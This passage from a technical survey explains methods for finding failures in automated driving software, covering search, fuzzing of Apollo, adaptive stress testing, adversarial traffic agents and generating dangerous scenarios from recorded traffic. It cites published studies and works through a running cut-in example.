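In random sampling, the engineer draws each parameter from its range, runs the scenario and repeats, without using the scores. Unlike in Monte Carlo simulation, the draws need not match how often each value occurs in ordinary traffic. If the engineer draws gaps evenly between 5 and 60 metres, about 24% of them are small enough for the old software to crash. Eleven runs would then have a 95% chance of producing at least one crash. Random sampling needs no assumptions about the software, and any number of computers can share the work.

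Random sampling becomes slow when a failure depends on several parameters at once. If a crash occurs in one of 100,000 combinations, a 95% chance of finding it requires about 300,000 runs. At 40 seconds per run, roughly what the 2019 simulations by Tuncali and colleagues took, a single computer would need about 4.5 months.

Simulated annealing uses the scores but keeps only one current scenario. At each step, the program makes a random change to the scenario and runs it. It accepts the change if the score falls. If the score rises, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, with a probability that gradually decreases. Accepting some of these changes early on helps the search leave a region where every small change makes the score worse. If the probability decreases too quickly, the search can still get stuck there.

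Evolutionary search works with a population of scenarios. An engineer might start with 20 random cut-ins, each with its own gap, merging speed and braking. The program simulates all 20 and keeps the five with the lowest scores. It then creates 20 new cut-ins by combining values from those five, such as the gap of one with the merging speed of another, and changing some values slightly at random. The method needs only a score for each run, not a slope, and it handles abrupt changes in the score better than methods that assume a smooth curve.

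The main drawback is the number of runs required. Fifty generations of 20 scenarios make 1,000 simulations, or about 11 hours at 40 seconds each. The population also tends to fill with near-copies of the first good scenario, so the search keeps finding the same failure. An engineer can restart the search or reward scenarios that differ from earlier ones, but both leave fewer runs for making each scenario more dangerous. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, argue that such methods scale badly to realistic traffic because there are too many possible combinations. They instead trained an adversary that chooses its moves during the run.

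Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations because it spends more computation on choosing each run. After the first few runs, the program fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score for every untried combination of parameters and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the scenario with the lowest value of:

predicted score − k × uncertainty

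The engineer chooses k. With a small k, the program stays close to the worst scenarios found so far, while a large k sends it to parts of the range it has hardly tried. After each run, the program adds the result to the model and recalculates the predictions. In a smooth problem with a few parameters, this can find a failure in tens of runs.

The method works less well with more than about twenty parameters, because the runs then lie too far apart to support useful predictions. Fitting a standard Gaussian process also becomes slow, taking about a thousand times as long with ten times as many runs. The model's usual assumption that similar scenarios have similar scores can also be wrong. In the cut-in example, it holds for the old software at every gap but fails for the new software at 16 metres, where the vehicle stops braking altogether. If such a jump lay in the middle of an otherwise safe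 range, the model would predict a good score there with high confidence, and the program might never test it.

### Colours, car models and other unordered parameters

Some parameters, such as a car's model and colour, have no natural order, so a search cannot follow a gradient from one value to another as it might with distance. These parameters matter because a neural network may fail on an odd combination of them. In one test image from Tuncali and colleagues, the network detected a pedestrian in white trousers but missed the white car nearby. When the researchers changed only the car's model, the network detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

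The usual remedy is a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters, or for any three if the engineer can run a longer list. In a 2018 experiment, Tuncali and colleagues simulated a street with parked cars and a jaywalking pedestrian. They varied 16 parameters, including the colours and models of five cars, the pedestrian's clothes and the presence of fog. Dividing the continuous parameters into steps gave 31.25 billion combinations, but a covering array of 47 tests included all 2,562 possible pairs of values. A list that covers only pairs may still miss a failure that requires three particular values.

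They then compared three ways of spending 200 simulations and repeated each 20 times. The first method drew every parameter at random. The second ran the 47 covering-array tests, chose those with scores closest to zero, and used the other 153 simulations to vary their continuous parameters at random. The third did the same but used simulated annealing instead of random variation. On average, the third method came closest to the boundary between a crash and a near miss, and the first did worst.

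This is decent evidence that a graded score helps locate the boundary, but not that the guided search finds more crashes, because the researchers noted that crashes were easy to find in this scenario. Their vehicle had a simple controller and relied on a single camera.

In the 2019 experiment, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a covering array of 195 tests produced 67 collisions. Tuncali and colleagues then applied simulated annealing to tests that the vehicle had passed, starting with the lowest score, and found five more collisions with a limit of 300 extra simulations. The second stage found fewer collisions, but it had the harder task of making safe runs fail.

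The 34% collision rate mainly reflects how severe the scenario was. The vehicle could be travelling at up to 30 m/s and, if it kept its speed, would be 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. At 30 m/s, that is 42 metres, but a car braking at 9 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. Some collisions were probably unavoidable unless the vehicle began to brake before the pedestrian entered its path. The experiment had no random-search baseline, so it does not show how much either stage improved on chance.

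### Fuzzing a complete driving system

Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes or misbehaves. The tester starts with valid inputs, known as seeds. The fuzzer changes a seed at random, runs the program and checks the result against a list of forbidden outcomes. A guided fuzzer also keeps the inputs that score well or reach new parts of the code, to change further. Many fuzzers for driving software choose which inputs to keep by evolutionary search, so the two methods overlap. Fuzzing mainly adds the seeds and the automatic checks. It misses failures when no seed leads to the relevant part of the software, or when the checks do not recognise them.

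In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) applied guided fuzzing to Apollo 7.0, an open-source release of Baidu's complete driving software. They focused on the planning software, which decides where the vehicle should go. Apollo sorts each driving situation into one of 14 types, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. The researchers read the code and found 80 possible transitions between these types, 30 of which they could test on the available maps. They combined those 30 with up to 32 kinds of behaviour by one other car, including cut-ins, to produce 712 seeds.

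For each seed, the fuzzer made several copies and randomly changed the other car's position, manoeuvre and initial speed, up to 40 km/h. It simulated the copies and kept the most promising for the next round. Three checks looked for a collision, a vehicle that stopped moving for too long, and a failure to reach the destination or complete an emergency stop.

The fuzzer found 520 failures in 20,635 tests. Kim and colleagues sorted these by hand into 156 distinct cases and then into 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. The number of root causes is more useful to a developer than the number of failures, since one fault can produce dozens of failures. In at least 407 of the 520 failures, the vehicle got stuck or did not complete its task rather than crashing, and some of the remaining 113 were also of this kind. Twenty failures were collisions with a car that had cut in, which Kim and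 colleagues put in a single category.

Two failures in Apollo show what such a search can reveal. In one, Apollo could reliably detect a stationary car from about 20 metres away and needed only about 6.5 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 6 m/s². It still hit the car because the part of the software that keeps the ride comfortable prevented full braking. In the other, the vehicle failed to change lanes near a stop sign and had to plan a new route. By then its front had crossed the stop line, so Apollo no longer recognised the situation as a stop sign. It never removed the virtual wall it uses to make the vehicle stop there, and the vehicle stood still indefinitely.

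A search based only on distance would have had little to guide it towards the second failure, in which the vehicle comes close to nothing. The fuzzer's own score is also rather crude. It is a weighted sum of the run's average distance to the other car, average distance from the centre of the lane, and average angle between the vehicle and the lane. An average can hide a near miss. By average distance, a vehicle that follows another car at 20 metres for a minute looks more dangerous than one that stays 60 metres away except for one second at half a metre. Ranking the two runs by smallest distance would reverse the order.

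Kim and colleagues also compared the fuzzer with three simpler versions in nine-hour runs. Random search found four distinct faults, 40% as many as the full system, and nothing new after three hours. The full system was still finding faults up to the seventh hour. Removing the evolutionary search or replacing the seeds from the code with random ones each reduced the number of faults by 30%, so the seeds contributed about as much as the search. The version without evolutionary search kept finding new faults after the full system had stopped, possibly because it spent less time on variations of failures it had already found.

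These counts are small and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the exact percentages may partly reflect chance. The comparison does show that random search is a weak but still useful baseline for a full driving system. The failures occurred in an open-source release tested with one other car on the road, so they are little evidence about the software in Baidu's robotaxis. They do seem to be real faults in the version tested, since the researchers corrected four of the 15 causes and those failures disappeared without obvious side effects.

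### When a search finds nothing

A single crash in simulation proves that the simulated vehicle can crash, though a poor simulator may produce crashes that would not happen on a road. A search that finds no crash proves much less, because the next scenario might have caused one. If the scenarios were sampled at random, an engineer can use the formula from Weng and colleagues to calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure. The formula requires independent samples, but an evolutionary or Bayesian search uses earlier results to choose each run, so its crash-free runs cannot be used to calculate this bound.

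Code coverage also indicates what a search might have missed. The tests by Kim and colleagues covered 83.63% of the relevant functions in Apollo's planning software but only 63.22% of the possible outcomes of decisions in the code. In one type of right turn, the vehicle was always too fast to enter the stage in which it should creep forward, so the code for that stage never ran and the tests could not have found a fault in it. Even complete coverage would not rule out missed faults, because the same line of code may work at one speed and fail at another.

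An engineer might instead try every scenario. In the cut-in example, steps of half a metre between 5 and 60 metres give 111 gaps. Dividing five parameters as finely gives about 17 billion combinations, which would take one computer about 21,000 years at 40 seconds each. The tests could still miss failures that occur between the steps. For example, one of Apollo's faults arose because two lanes on the map were 3.88 metres apart and the software permitted lane changes only up to 3.80 metres.

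Minnerup and Knoll, in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems against Sensor and Actuator Error Combinations* (2014), made a nearly exhaustive search feasible for a small problem. A car had to reverse between two walls 3.2 metres apart while its estimate of its own position could jump by 0.1 metres at any time. They divided the run into one-second pieces, saved the state of the simulator and the driving software after each piece, and continued from there with every possible error. If two branches reached almost the same position and direction, Minnerup and Knoll continued only one.

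The whole search took 4,414 pieces and 173 seconds of computing. Without merging similar branches, it would have taken more than a trillion simulated seconds. The search found a collision in which the position error was first to the left, then to the right. A constant error in either direction would not have revealed the problem.

If this search had found no crash, that would have been stronger evidence of safety than finding none by random sampling, but not proof. The search covered only the errors on the list. It also assumed that two states in the same grid cell, 0.1 metres wide and 0.02 radians (about one degree) in direction, lead to the same outcome, although the driving software may hold other information that differs between them.

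Formal verification can cover every value in a range, including those that fall between test runs. For example, the braking calculation for the cut-in proves that a vehicle that always responds within one second and then brakes at 6 m/s² will avoid the car ahead from any gap above 18.3 metres. But Tuncali and colleagues pointed out that no general algorithm can decide such questions for every system of this kind. Engineers therefore usually have to simplify the vehicle first, and Minnerup and Knoll objected that the proof then applies to the simplified model and not to the software that drives the car.

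In the cut-in example, an engineer could use the new software's response time of 0.8 seconds and its braking to prove that the vehicle would hit the car ahead at no more than 4 m/s if the gap starts at 15 metres. The actual impact speed is 10 m/s, because the equations leave out the software's rule for ignoring close objects.

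## Adversaries that choose each move during the test

Most of the searches described so far fix a scenario's parameters before the run begins, which works badly when a crash depends on how road users respond to each other. A Google test car once collided with a bus during a lane change because, according to *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its software relied on a wrong assumption about how the bus would behave. A test that set only the starting positions and speeds might never have produced that crash.

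Suppose the merging car in the cut-in example can choose one of five accelerations every half second. Over ten seconds it makes 20 choices, which gives about 95 trillion possible sequences. An engineer could treat the choices as 20 ordinary parameters, but Bayesian optimisation starts to become less effective at about that number, and a single score for the whole run doesn't show which choices mattered. The choices also depend on each other. Hard braking is most dangerous just after the vehicle under test has released its own brakes. If the search changes an early move slightly, the vehicle under test responds at a different moment, and the later moves come at the wrong time.

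Instead of fixing the other road users' paths in advance, a test can use an adversary, a program that controls them and chooses each move during the run. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, note that fixed paths are less flexible than reactive behaviour but easier to control. In a deterministic simulator, a fixed list of moves can reproduce any crash that a reactive adversary finds. The adversary's advantage is in finding crashes, because the search can keep promising opening moves and vary only the later ones.

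### The most likely failure path

Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure that would take the least unusual behaviour to produce. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, introduced it in 2015 for aircraft. They treated the test as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For a car, it has four parts:

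- The state s contains everything the simulator needs to continue, such as the positions and speeds of all road users and the memory of the driving software.
- The action x is the adversary's next move, for example a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading.
- In the transition, the simulator applies the move, lets the vehicle under test respond, and advances time by one step.
- The reward is a number that the adversary receives after each step and tries to maximize in total.

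Let p(x | s) be the probability of move x in state s in ordinary traffic. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these values. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, maximizes a sum, so the method uses logarithms to turn the product into one:

most likely failure path = the sequence with the largest sum of log p(xₜ | sₜ), among all sequences that end in a failure

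Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this reward:

- log p(x | s) for each move before the run ends
- a bonus R if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the distance by which the failure was missed

The bonus R has to be large enough for a failure to score higher than an ordinary run. Suppose the most likely failure has a summed log-probability of −30, while an ordinary run has −5 and ends two metres from a collision. The ordinary run scores −5 − 2 = −7, so the failure scores higher only if R is more than 23.

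This reward does not depend on how bad a failure is. Suppose the car in the cut-in example merges with a gap of 20 metres, which the old software can handle if the car then keeps a steady speed. The adversary chooses the car's braking once a second. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the impact speeds follow from the braking calculation.

| | Gentle braking | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
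| Deceleration of the merging car | 1 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Probability of each move | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.001, 0.8 |
| Probability of the path | 0.025 | 0.0008 |
| Summed log-probability | −3.7 | −7.1 |
| Impact speed | 5.1 m/s | 18.7 m/s |

Adaptive stress testing would choose gentle braking, and a search for the maximum loss would choose emergency braking. Gentle braking is more useful to the developer here, because a vehicle that braked at once would avoid the crash. At 6 m/s², no response time is short enough to avoid the emergency-braking crash. Gentle braking is about 31 times as probable, but emergency braking would account for more deaths if its faster impact were more than 31 times as likely to kill someone. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, therefore collected many likely failures and recorded the closing speed at impact for each, so that they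 could compare vehicles by severity as well.

The most likely path may also belong to an uncommon type of failure. Suppose one type can happen in only one way, with probability 0.025, and another can happen in 100 ways, with probability 0.001 each. The second type is four times as common, but the method returns the path from the first.

### From aircraft to a pedestrian crossing

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers had tested its predecessor, TCAS, by varying a few parameters of head-on encounters. This limited the failures they could find and made it hard to estimate how likely each one was. In the new tests, the adversary chose how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

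It chose by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from computer Go. The program keeps a tree of the moves it has tried. At each point in the tree, it picks the move with the highest value of:

average reward from here on + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of times the search has reached this point, and n is the number of times it has tried this move there. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and the engineer sets its weight with c. Where the tree ends, the search makes random moves until the run is over, then updates the averages along the path. ACAS X came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search could not save a situation and return to it. It set the simulator's random seed at each step and went back to earlier situations by replaying the seeds from the start.

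In the 2018 tests, the search found a near mid-air collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain Monte Carlo simulation found none. In one failure, ACAS X issued a climb instruction to one aircraft, and its simulated pilot took five seconds to respond. In that time the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the first aircraft climbed towards the other from below.

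*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph (11.2 m/s). At every step, the adversary chose each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity. The car followed simple rules and ignored anyone who was not yet on the road.

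The study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the relative positions and velocities as input and outputs a probability distribution over possible next moves. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network to make the moves that led to higher rewards more likely. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a path with less unusual behaviour.

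| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Reward, tree search | Reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The network earned a better reward than tree search in all three scenarios, even after Koren and colleagues removed the sensor errors from tree search's paths. Its advantage in speed is less certain. They wrote that the network needed less than 1% of the steps tree search did, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. They had also multiplied tree search's average step count by 100 to allow for repeated runs. A single tree search in the second scenario took about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, far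 fewer than the network needed to finish training.

In the first and third scenarios, a pedestrian walked into the car's path, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. In the second, the pedestrian walked almost normally, but the car responded too late because it had ignored anyone beyond the kerb. The second scenario involved the least unusual behaviour of the three and was the only one that suggested a fix, which is for the car to watch people before they step onto the road.

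These rankings depend on the assumed probabilities. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average keep walking in a straight line, whatever the car does. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a more realistic simulated pedestrian, which has human limits of perception and movement and reproduces ten documented features of how people cross roads. Engineers can also take probabilities from models learned from recorded traffic. Moss and colleagues estimated the probabilities of sensor errors from repeated simulations, because many simulators do not supply them.

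The reward in the crossing experiment also only roughly approximated log-probability. For each move it subtracted a penalty of log(1 + M), where M is the move's distance from the average in standard deviations. The penalty is 1.6 for one move of four standard deviations and 2.8 in total for four moves of one standard deviation. The single large move therefore receives the smaller penalty, even though the four small moves are about 400 times as likely under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues assumed for pedestrians.

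### Other drivers trained to cause failures

An engineer who wants to know what other drivers could do to the vehicle at worst can drop the probabilities and reward the adversary for the vehicle's failures alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, did this for a vehicle that had to move into the left lane within 300 metres and 30 seconds. A single adversary controlled three cars, one ahead of the vehicle and two in the left lane, between which it had to merge. The three could accelerate and brake but not steer. The adversary's reward was:

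−(vehicle's driving reward) + β × (rule penalty)

The vehicle's reward was 100 for completing the lane change, −50 for a crash, and otherwise a small amount for speed. The rule penalty was −50 if one of the adversary's cars broke a traffic law.

Chen and colleagues tested two drivers. One used written rules to judge whether a gap was large enough, and the other had learned when to change lanes from ordinary simulated traffic. In ordinary traffic, both completed more than 99% of their lane changes (99.2% for the learned driver). Against the adversaries, the learned driver crashed in 90.6% of runs. The rule-based driver completed only 7.1% of its lane changes, but it avoided a crash in most runs because it stayed in its lane when the other cars blocked it. Success rates fell sharply for both drivers, so the crash rate is needed to show that the rule-based driver usually failed safely.

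The 90.6% is evidence that the learned driver depends on other cars behaving as they did in its training. Like other worst-case results, it is not a crash rate, since three drivers with perfect information would hardly ever cooperate against a fourth on a real road. Other researchers do estimate crash rates, using trained adversaries that intervene only at critical moments.

Chen and colleagues compared their adversaries with ordinary traffic, not with random aggressive driving, so their results do not show how much the training contributed. Trained adversaries have not always outperformed random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier study in which reinforcement learning with many simultaneous objectives had found failures better than random testing. Under equal conditions, the replication found no statistically significant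 difference between the two. A deep-learning adversary with a single objective, however, did significantly better than random testing.

Newer adversaries differ mainly in their objectives. The one in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) plans several moves ahead to cause collisions and other safety-critical events. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) instead trains an adversary to reduce the vehicle's whole driving reward. This also reveals failures without a collision, such as a vehicle stalling at a junction. Similar failures made up most of those in Apollo.

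### Repeated attacks and deliberate collisions

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an adversary little incentive to look for another attack once it has found one that earns a high reward. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. Adaptive stress testing returned 25 failures, the maximum they had asked for, all of one type in which the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

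They added a reward for finding failures that differ from earlier ones. The program divides each new failure path into a fixed number of segments, finds the average position in each, and measures how far these positions lie from those in the failures already found. With the same number of search iterations, it again returned 25 failures. In four, the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car came too close to the first. The other 15 still involved pedestrians approaching the car.

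Finding ten relevant failures instead of none is an improvement, but the measure compares routes, not the causes of the failures. Two pedestrians who approach the same stopped car from opposite sides follow very different routes, but the developer learns the same thing from both.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 adversaries against each driver, starting from different random networks. They left out the random exploration that normally helps a learner escape a mediocre solution, because they wanted each adversary to settle on the attack nearest its starting point. An algorithm then grouped the adversaries by the traffic situations they produced, and opened a new group whenever one differed from all the others by more than a set threshold. Most groups for the rule-based driver involved blocking. The learned driver sometimes drove into the car ahead and sometimes stopped although it had room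 to change lanes. The method requires 100 training runs for each driver, and the number of attack types it finds depends on the threshold.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gets varied behaviour from a single adversary. Its network represents the possible next moves as a mixture of several bell curves, so it can favour both hard braking and hard acceleration instead of averaging the two. When collisions were judged against a reference driver that models a careful human, 88.7% were attributable to the vehicle under test, about twice the share for the best competing method. With only one bell curve, that share fell by nearly half and many more scenarios were infeasible, although the collisions varied about as much in severity.

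Adversaries also learn to drive into the vehicle under test. In the lane-change experiment, the adversary received a reward of 50 for a crash. With β at 0.1, the penalty for breaking a traffic law was only 5, and the car behind learned to accelerate into the vehicle. With β at 1, the penalty for one violation cancelled the reward for the crash. Chen and colleagues chose that value because the resulting attacks seemed neither too aggressive nor too timid, so their 90.6% depends partly on a judgement about how badly other drivers may behave.

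Corso and colleagues changed the definition of failure instead. They counted a crash only if the vehicle had broken a set of formal driving rules, known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for more than a chosen share of the run. The vehicle was not at fault in most crashes found with the original reward, but in most of those found with the new one, it broke the rules for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept it from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead. Deliberate collisions are also a problem when developers use the adversary to train a driver as well as to test it. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that unsolvable cases, such as a sudden rear-end collision from a blind spot, make the trained driver worse in normal traffic.

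An adversary will also exploit gaps in the simulator. In some of the failures that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot suddenly climbed or descended towards a passing aircraft. Real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that makes this less likely, but the simulator left out the alert's effect. A better reward would not have corrected this omission, and noticing it required knowledge of the system. The ACAS X developers likewise recognised one of the three-aircraft failures as a known fault in how the aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres.

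### Testing again after a software update

An adversary trained against one version of the software may be a poor test of the next. Replaying its old attacks is quick, but if the new version brakes half a second earlier, they may fail to expose a fault that is still there. Training from scratch is slow. The 800,000 steps in the simplest crossing scenario amount to at least 8,000 runs if none lasts more than 100 steps. At 40 seconds per run, that takes nearly four days on one computer.

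Lee and colleagues developed a version of their method that searches directly for cases an update handles worse. It runs the old and new systems side by side in two simulators with the same random seeds, and rewards the adversary when the new system fails and the old one does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS in 2,700 encounters. ACAS X failed in ten that TCAS handled safely, and with the roles reversed, TCAS failed in 22 that ACAS X handled safely. ACAS X was safer overall, but it warned later to reduce needless alerts, which sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

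The same search could miss the fault in the updated cut-in software. With a steady merging car, the new version crashes only at gaps below 16.3 metres, where the old version crashes too, so no gap makes the new version alone fail. The engineer would have to define failure by severity, for example as an impact above 7 m/s. At a gap of 15 metres, the old version would then pass with an impact at 6.3 m/s, and the new one would fail with an impact at 10 m/s.

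## Turning recorded traffic into dangerous scenarios

In the lane-change and crossing experiments, the adversaries moved through traffic that researchers had set up by hand. A recorded scene is a more realistic starting point because it has an actual road layout and the movements of real road users. Few recordings contain any danger, as Ding and colleagues pointed out, so engineers take an ordinary one and change how one or more road users move until the vehicle under test is in danger.

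### Moving a recorded vehicle

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, did this for driving systems that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They began with 5,000 recordings from North American cities and looked in each for the six seconds in which a different choice of path would most often have led to a collision. This left 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for testing. For each scene, their program repeats a loop:

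1. Choose a vehicle close enough to reach the vehicle under test.
2. Change its starting position, speed and direction slightly, and its acceleration and steering at each moment, all within fixed limits. A simple model of how a car moves turns these values into a path.
3. Replace this path with the nearest one from a set of physically possible paths that hit no other road user and leave the human driver's recorded path clear.
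4. Alter the lidar data to match.
5. Give the driving system one second of this data and let it plan the next five seconds.
6. Score the plan, and use the scores so far to choose the next change.

Moving a car in recorded lidar data also requires moving its shadow, the area behind it that the laser pulses can't reach. The program deletes the car's points at the old position and fills the old shadow with simulated background. It then inserts a simulated car at the new position and deletes whatever that car now hides. If the car hides a pedestrian, the driving system has to plan without seeing them. A test that gives the planner everyone's exact position cannot reveal failures caused by hidden road users.

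The score combines a collision cost with the distance between the system's plan and the path the human driver took. With this score, the search caused collisions in 32.0% of scenes, compared with 13.5% when Wang and colleagues used only the closest distance to another vehicle, as an earlier method had. They chose the changes by Bayesian optimisation. In a comparison of search methods, Bayesian optimisation caused collisions in 28.5% of scenes with 75 runs per scene, while a genetic algorithm caused them in 23.3% with 1,600 runs.

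The table shows the percentage of scenes in which each of four driving systems collided. The imitation system copies human driving directly from sensor data, and the other three also detect other road users and predict their movements.

| Driving system | Within 3 s, recorded | Within 3 s, altered | Within 5 s, recorded | Within 5 s, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.7 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 25.2 |
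| NMP | 2.6 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 42.2 |
| PLT | 1.3 | 5.5 | 12.1 | 31.6 |
| P3 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 32.0 |

On average, the five-second collision rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%. That is an increase of about 136%, not "over 200%" as the paper states, but still large for a change to a single vehicle. The altered vehicle was not always involved in the crash. In one scene, changing the movement of a nearby bus led the driving system to hit a pedestrian crossing the road.

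Wang and colleagues also tested each system on scenes made for the others. Scenes made for P3, the best system on the original recordings, were hard for every system. The imitation system collided in 26.4% of them, slightly more often than in the scenes made for it. But P3 collided in only 6.8% of the scenes made for the imitation system, a lower rate than in the unaltered recordings. Dangerous scenes built with a weak driving system may therefore be nearly useless for testing a better one.

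### Why a fixed plan crashes too often

P3 collided in 8.5% of ordinary six-second scenes, a rate far too high for a car on the road. The rate was this high because the test was open-loop, meaning that the system planned once and then followed its plan for five seconds, whatever happened. A real vehicle revises its plan several times a second. In the altered scenes, P3 collided in 3.9% within three seconds and in 32.0% within five, so nearly nine-tenths of its collisions came in the last two seconds, when its information was oldest.

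The error is larger if the vehicle under test repeats its recorded path instead of planning. In the cut-in example, a replayed vehicle keeps driving at 30 m/s behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, so within five seconds it hits that car from any initial gap of up to 50 metres. Over the range of 5 to 60 metres, 82% of gaps end in a crash, compared with about 24% for the old software. In the difference, 58% of the gaps, the crash happens only because the replayed vehicle doesn't react to the car ahead.

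Open-loop tests can also miss failures that develop through a series of responses. For example, a vehicle might brake too late, swerve, and then meet a car in the next lane. A test with a single plan may end before that happens.

Closed-loop generation avoids both errors but takes more computation. The vehicle's software has to run throughout every candidate scenario, and a lidar simulator has to produce new data along whatever path the vehicle takes. Wang and colleagues could reuse the simulated background across candidates because the sensor's path stayed fixed during the search.

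### Keeping the movement human-like

AdvSim's limits exclude paths that a car could not physically drive, but not those that no person would choose. STRIVE, a method from 2022, draws on recorded traffic to make odd behaviour less likely. Engineers first train a neural network to compress a vehicle's movement over the next few seconds into a short list of numbers, z, and to turn any such list back into a path. Typical driving gives values of z close to zero, and unusual driving gives values further out. The search changes z instead of the path itself. In its simplest form, it minimizes:

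distance to the vehicle under test + λ × (sum of the squares of the numbers in z)

The second term is small for ordinary movements, and the engineer sets its weight with λ. If the values of z follow a standard bell curve, this term is proportional to the negative log-probability of the movement, apart from a constant. The search then makes much the same trade-off as adaptive stress testing, but with probabilities learned from traffic instead of assumed.

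STRIVE takes a recorded scene and a planner, and adjusts the movements of all the surrounding vehicles to cause a crash. According to *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, it then runs a second optimisation to find a path that would have let the vehicle under test avoid the crash, and accepts the scenario only if it finds one. This excludes many unavoidable crashes. But the second optimisation covers the whole scene at once, so the path it finds may start avoiding the attacking vehicle before a real driver could have known of the danger.

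KING, also from 2022, is fast because it uses a differentiable simulator, in which every step of the movement is a formula with a known slope. In the cut-in example, if the merging car brakes 1 m/s² harder for the first half second of a five-second run and the vehicle behind doesn't respond, the final gap is 2.4 metres smaller. If it brakes harder in the last half second instead, the gap is only 0.1 metres smaller. An ordinary search would need a separate run to measure the effect of each half second. A differentiable simulator calculates all ten effects from one run, so the program can change the whole path at once in the most harmful direction.

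The slopes are exact for the merging car, but they include the response of the vehicle under test only if its software is also differentiable. Otherwise, the program has to treat that response as fixed, make a small change and run the scene again. The movement formulas keep the path physically possible but don't describe how people drive, so the method needs other penalties, or small changes to real traffic, to keep the behaviour plausible.

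Diffusion models learn human-like movement by a different route. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded paths in many small steps, and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate a scene, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, taking account of the map and of how each vehicle has moved so far. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorDrive*, used 50 such steps. To steer the result towards danger, the program estimates the finished path at each step and adjusts it:

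corrected path = estimated path − step size × slope of J

J is a loss that the engineer designs, for example the distance between the attacker and the vehicle under test. The next step removes more noise and makes the path more typical again, which works against the steering because dangerous manoeuvres are untypical. The researchers who developed the role-typed specifications first tried to steer the model this way, but found that each denoising step pulled the vehicles back towards normal driving. They now let the model finish and then edit the result.

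### Attacks that cancel themselves

Some diffusion methods generate the paths of the vehicle under test and the other road users together, using one loss for the whole scene. That loss has to make the attacker cut in close while keeping the vehicle under test safe, and these aims conflict. Often the easiest way to keep the vehicle safe is to move the attacker away, which removes the intended danger.

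*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* assigns each clause of the requirement to one road user, its owner, and the clause can change only that road user's movement. The program first optimises the attacker against the original path of the vehicle under test. It then holds the attack fixed and works out a response, which can begin no sooner than 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible.

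The researchers tested this on 400 cases, half of them cut-ins and half with a braking car ahead. They counted a scenario as valid if the attack was a real threat to a vehicle that did not react, the generated response avoided a collision, and the attacker stayed on the road and hit no one else. The original scene also had to fail this check. They wrote the final checks as separate code to reduce the risk of bias in evaluating their own work.

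Their method produced a valid scenario in 71% of cases, compared with 57% for the best version with hand-set weights. Letting each clause move both vehicles reduced the rate to 1%. When they kept each clause's owner but optimised both vehicles together, the rate fell only to 66%, but the attacker now collided with the original path in 41% of the cut-ins, although the specification required only an unsafe gap. The standard guidance of CTG++, an earlier diffusion method that steers all road users at once, produced valid scenarios in 1 of 100 cut-in cases and 27 of 100 braking cases. In all its outputs, the vehicle under test reacted before the attack began.

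### From a written description to a scenario

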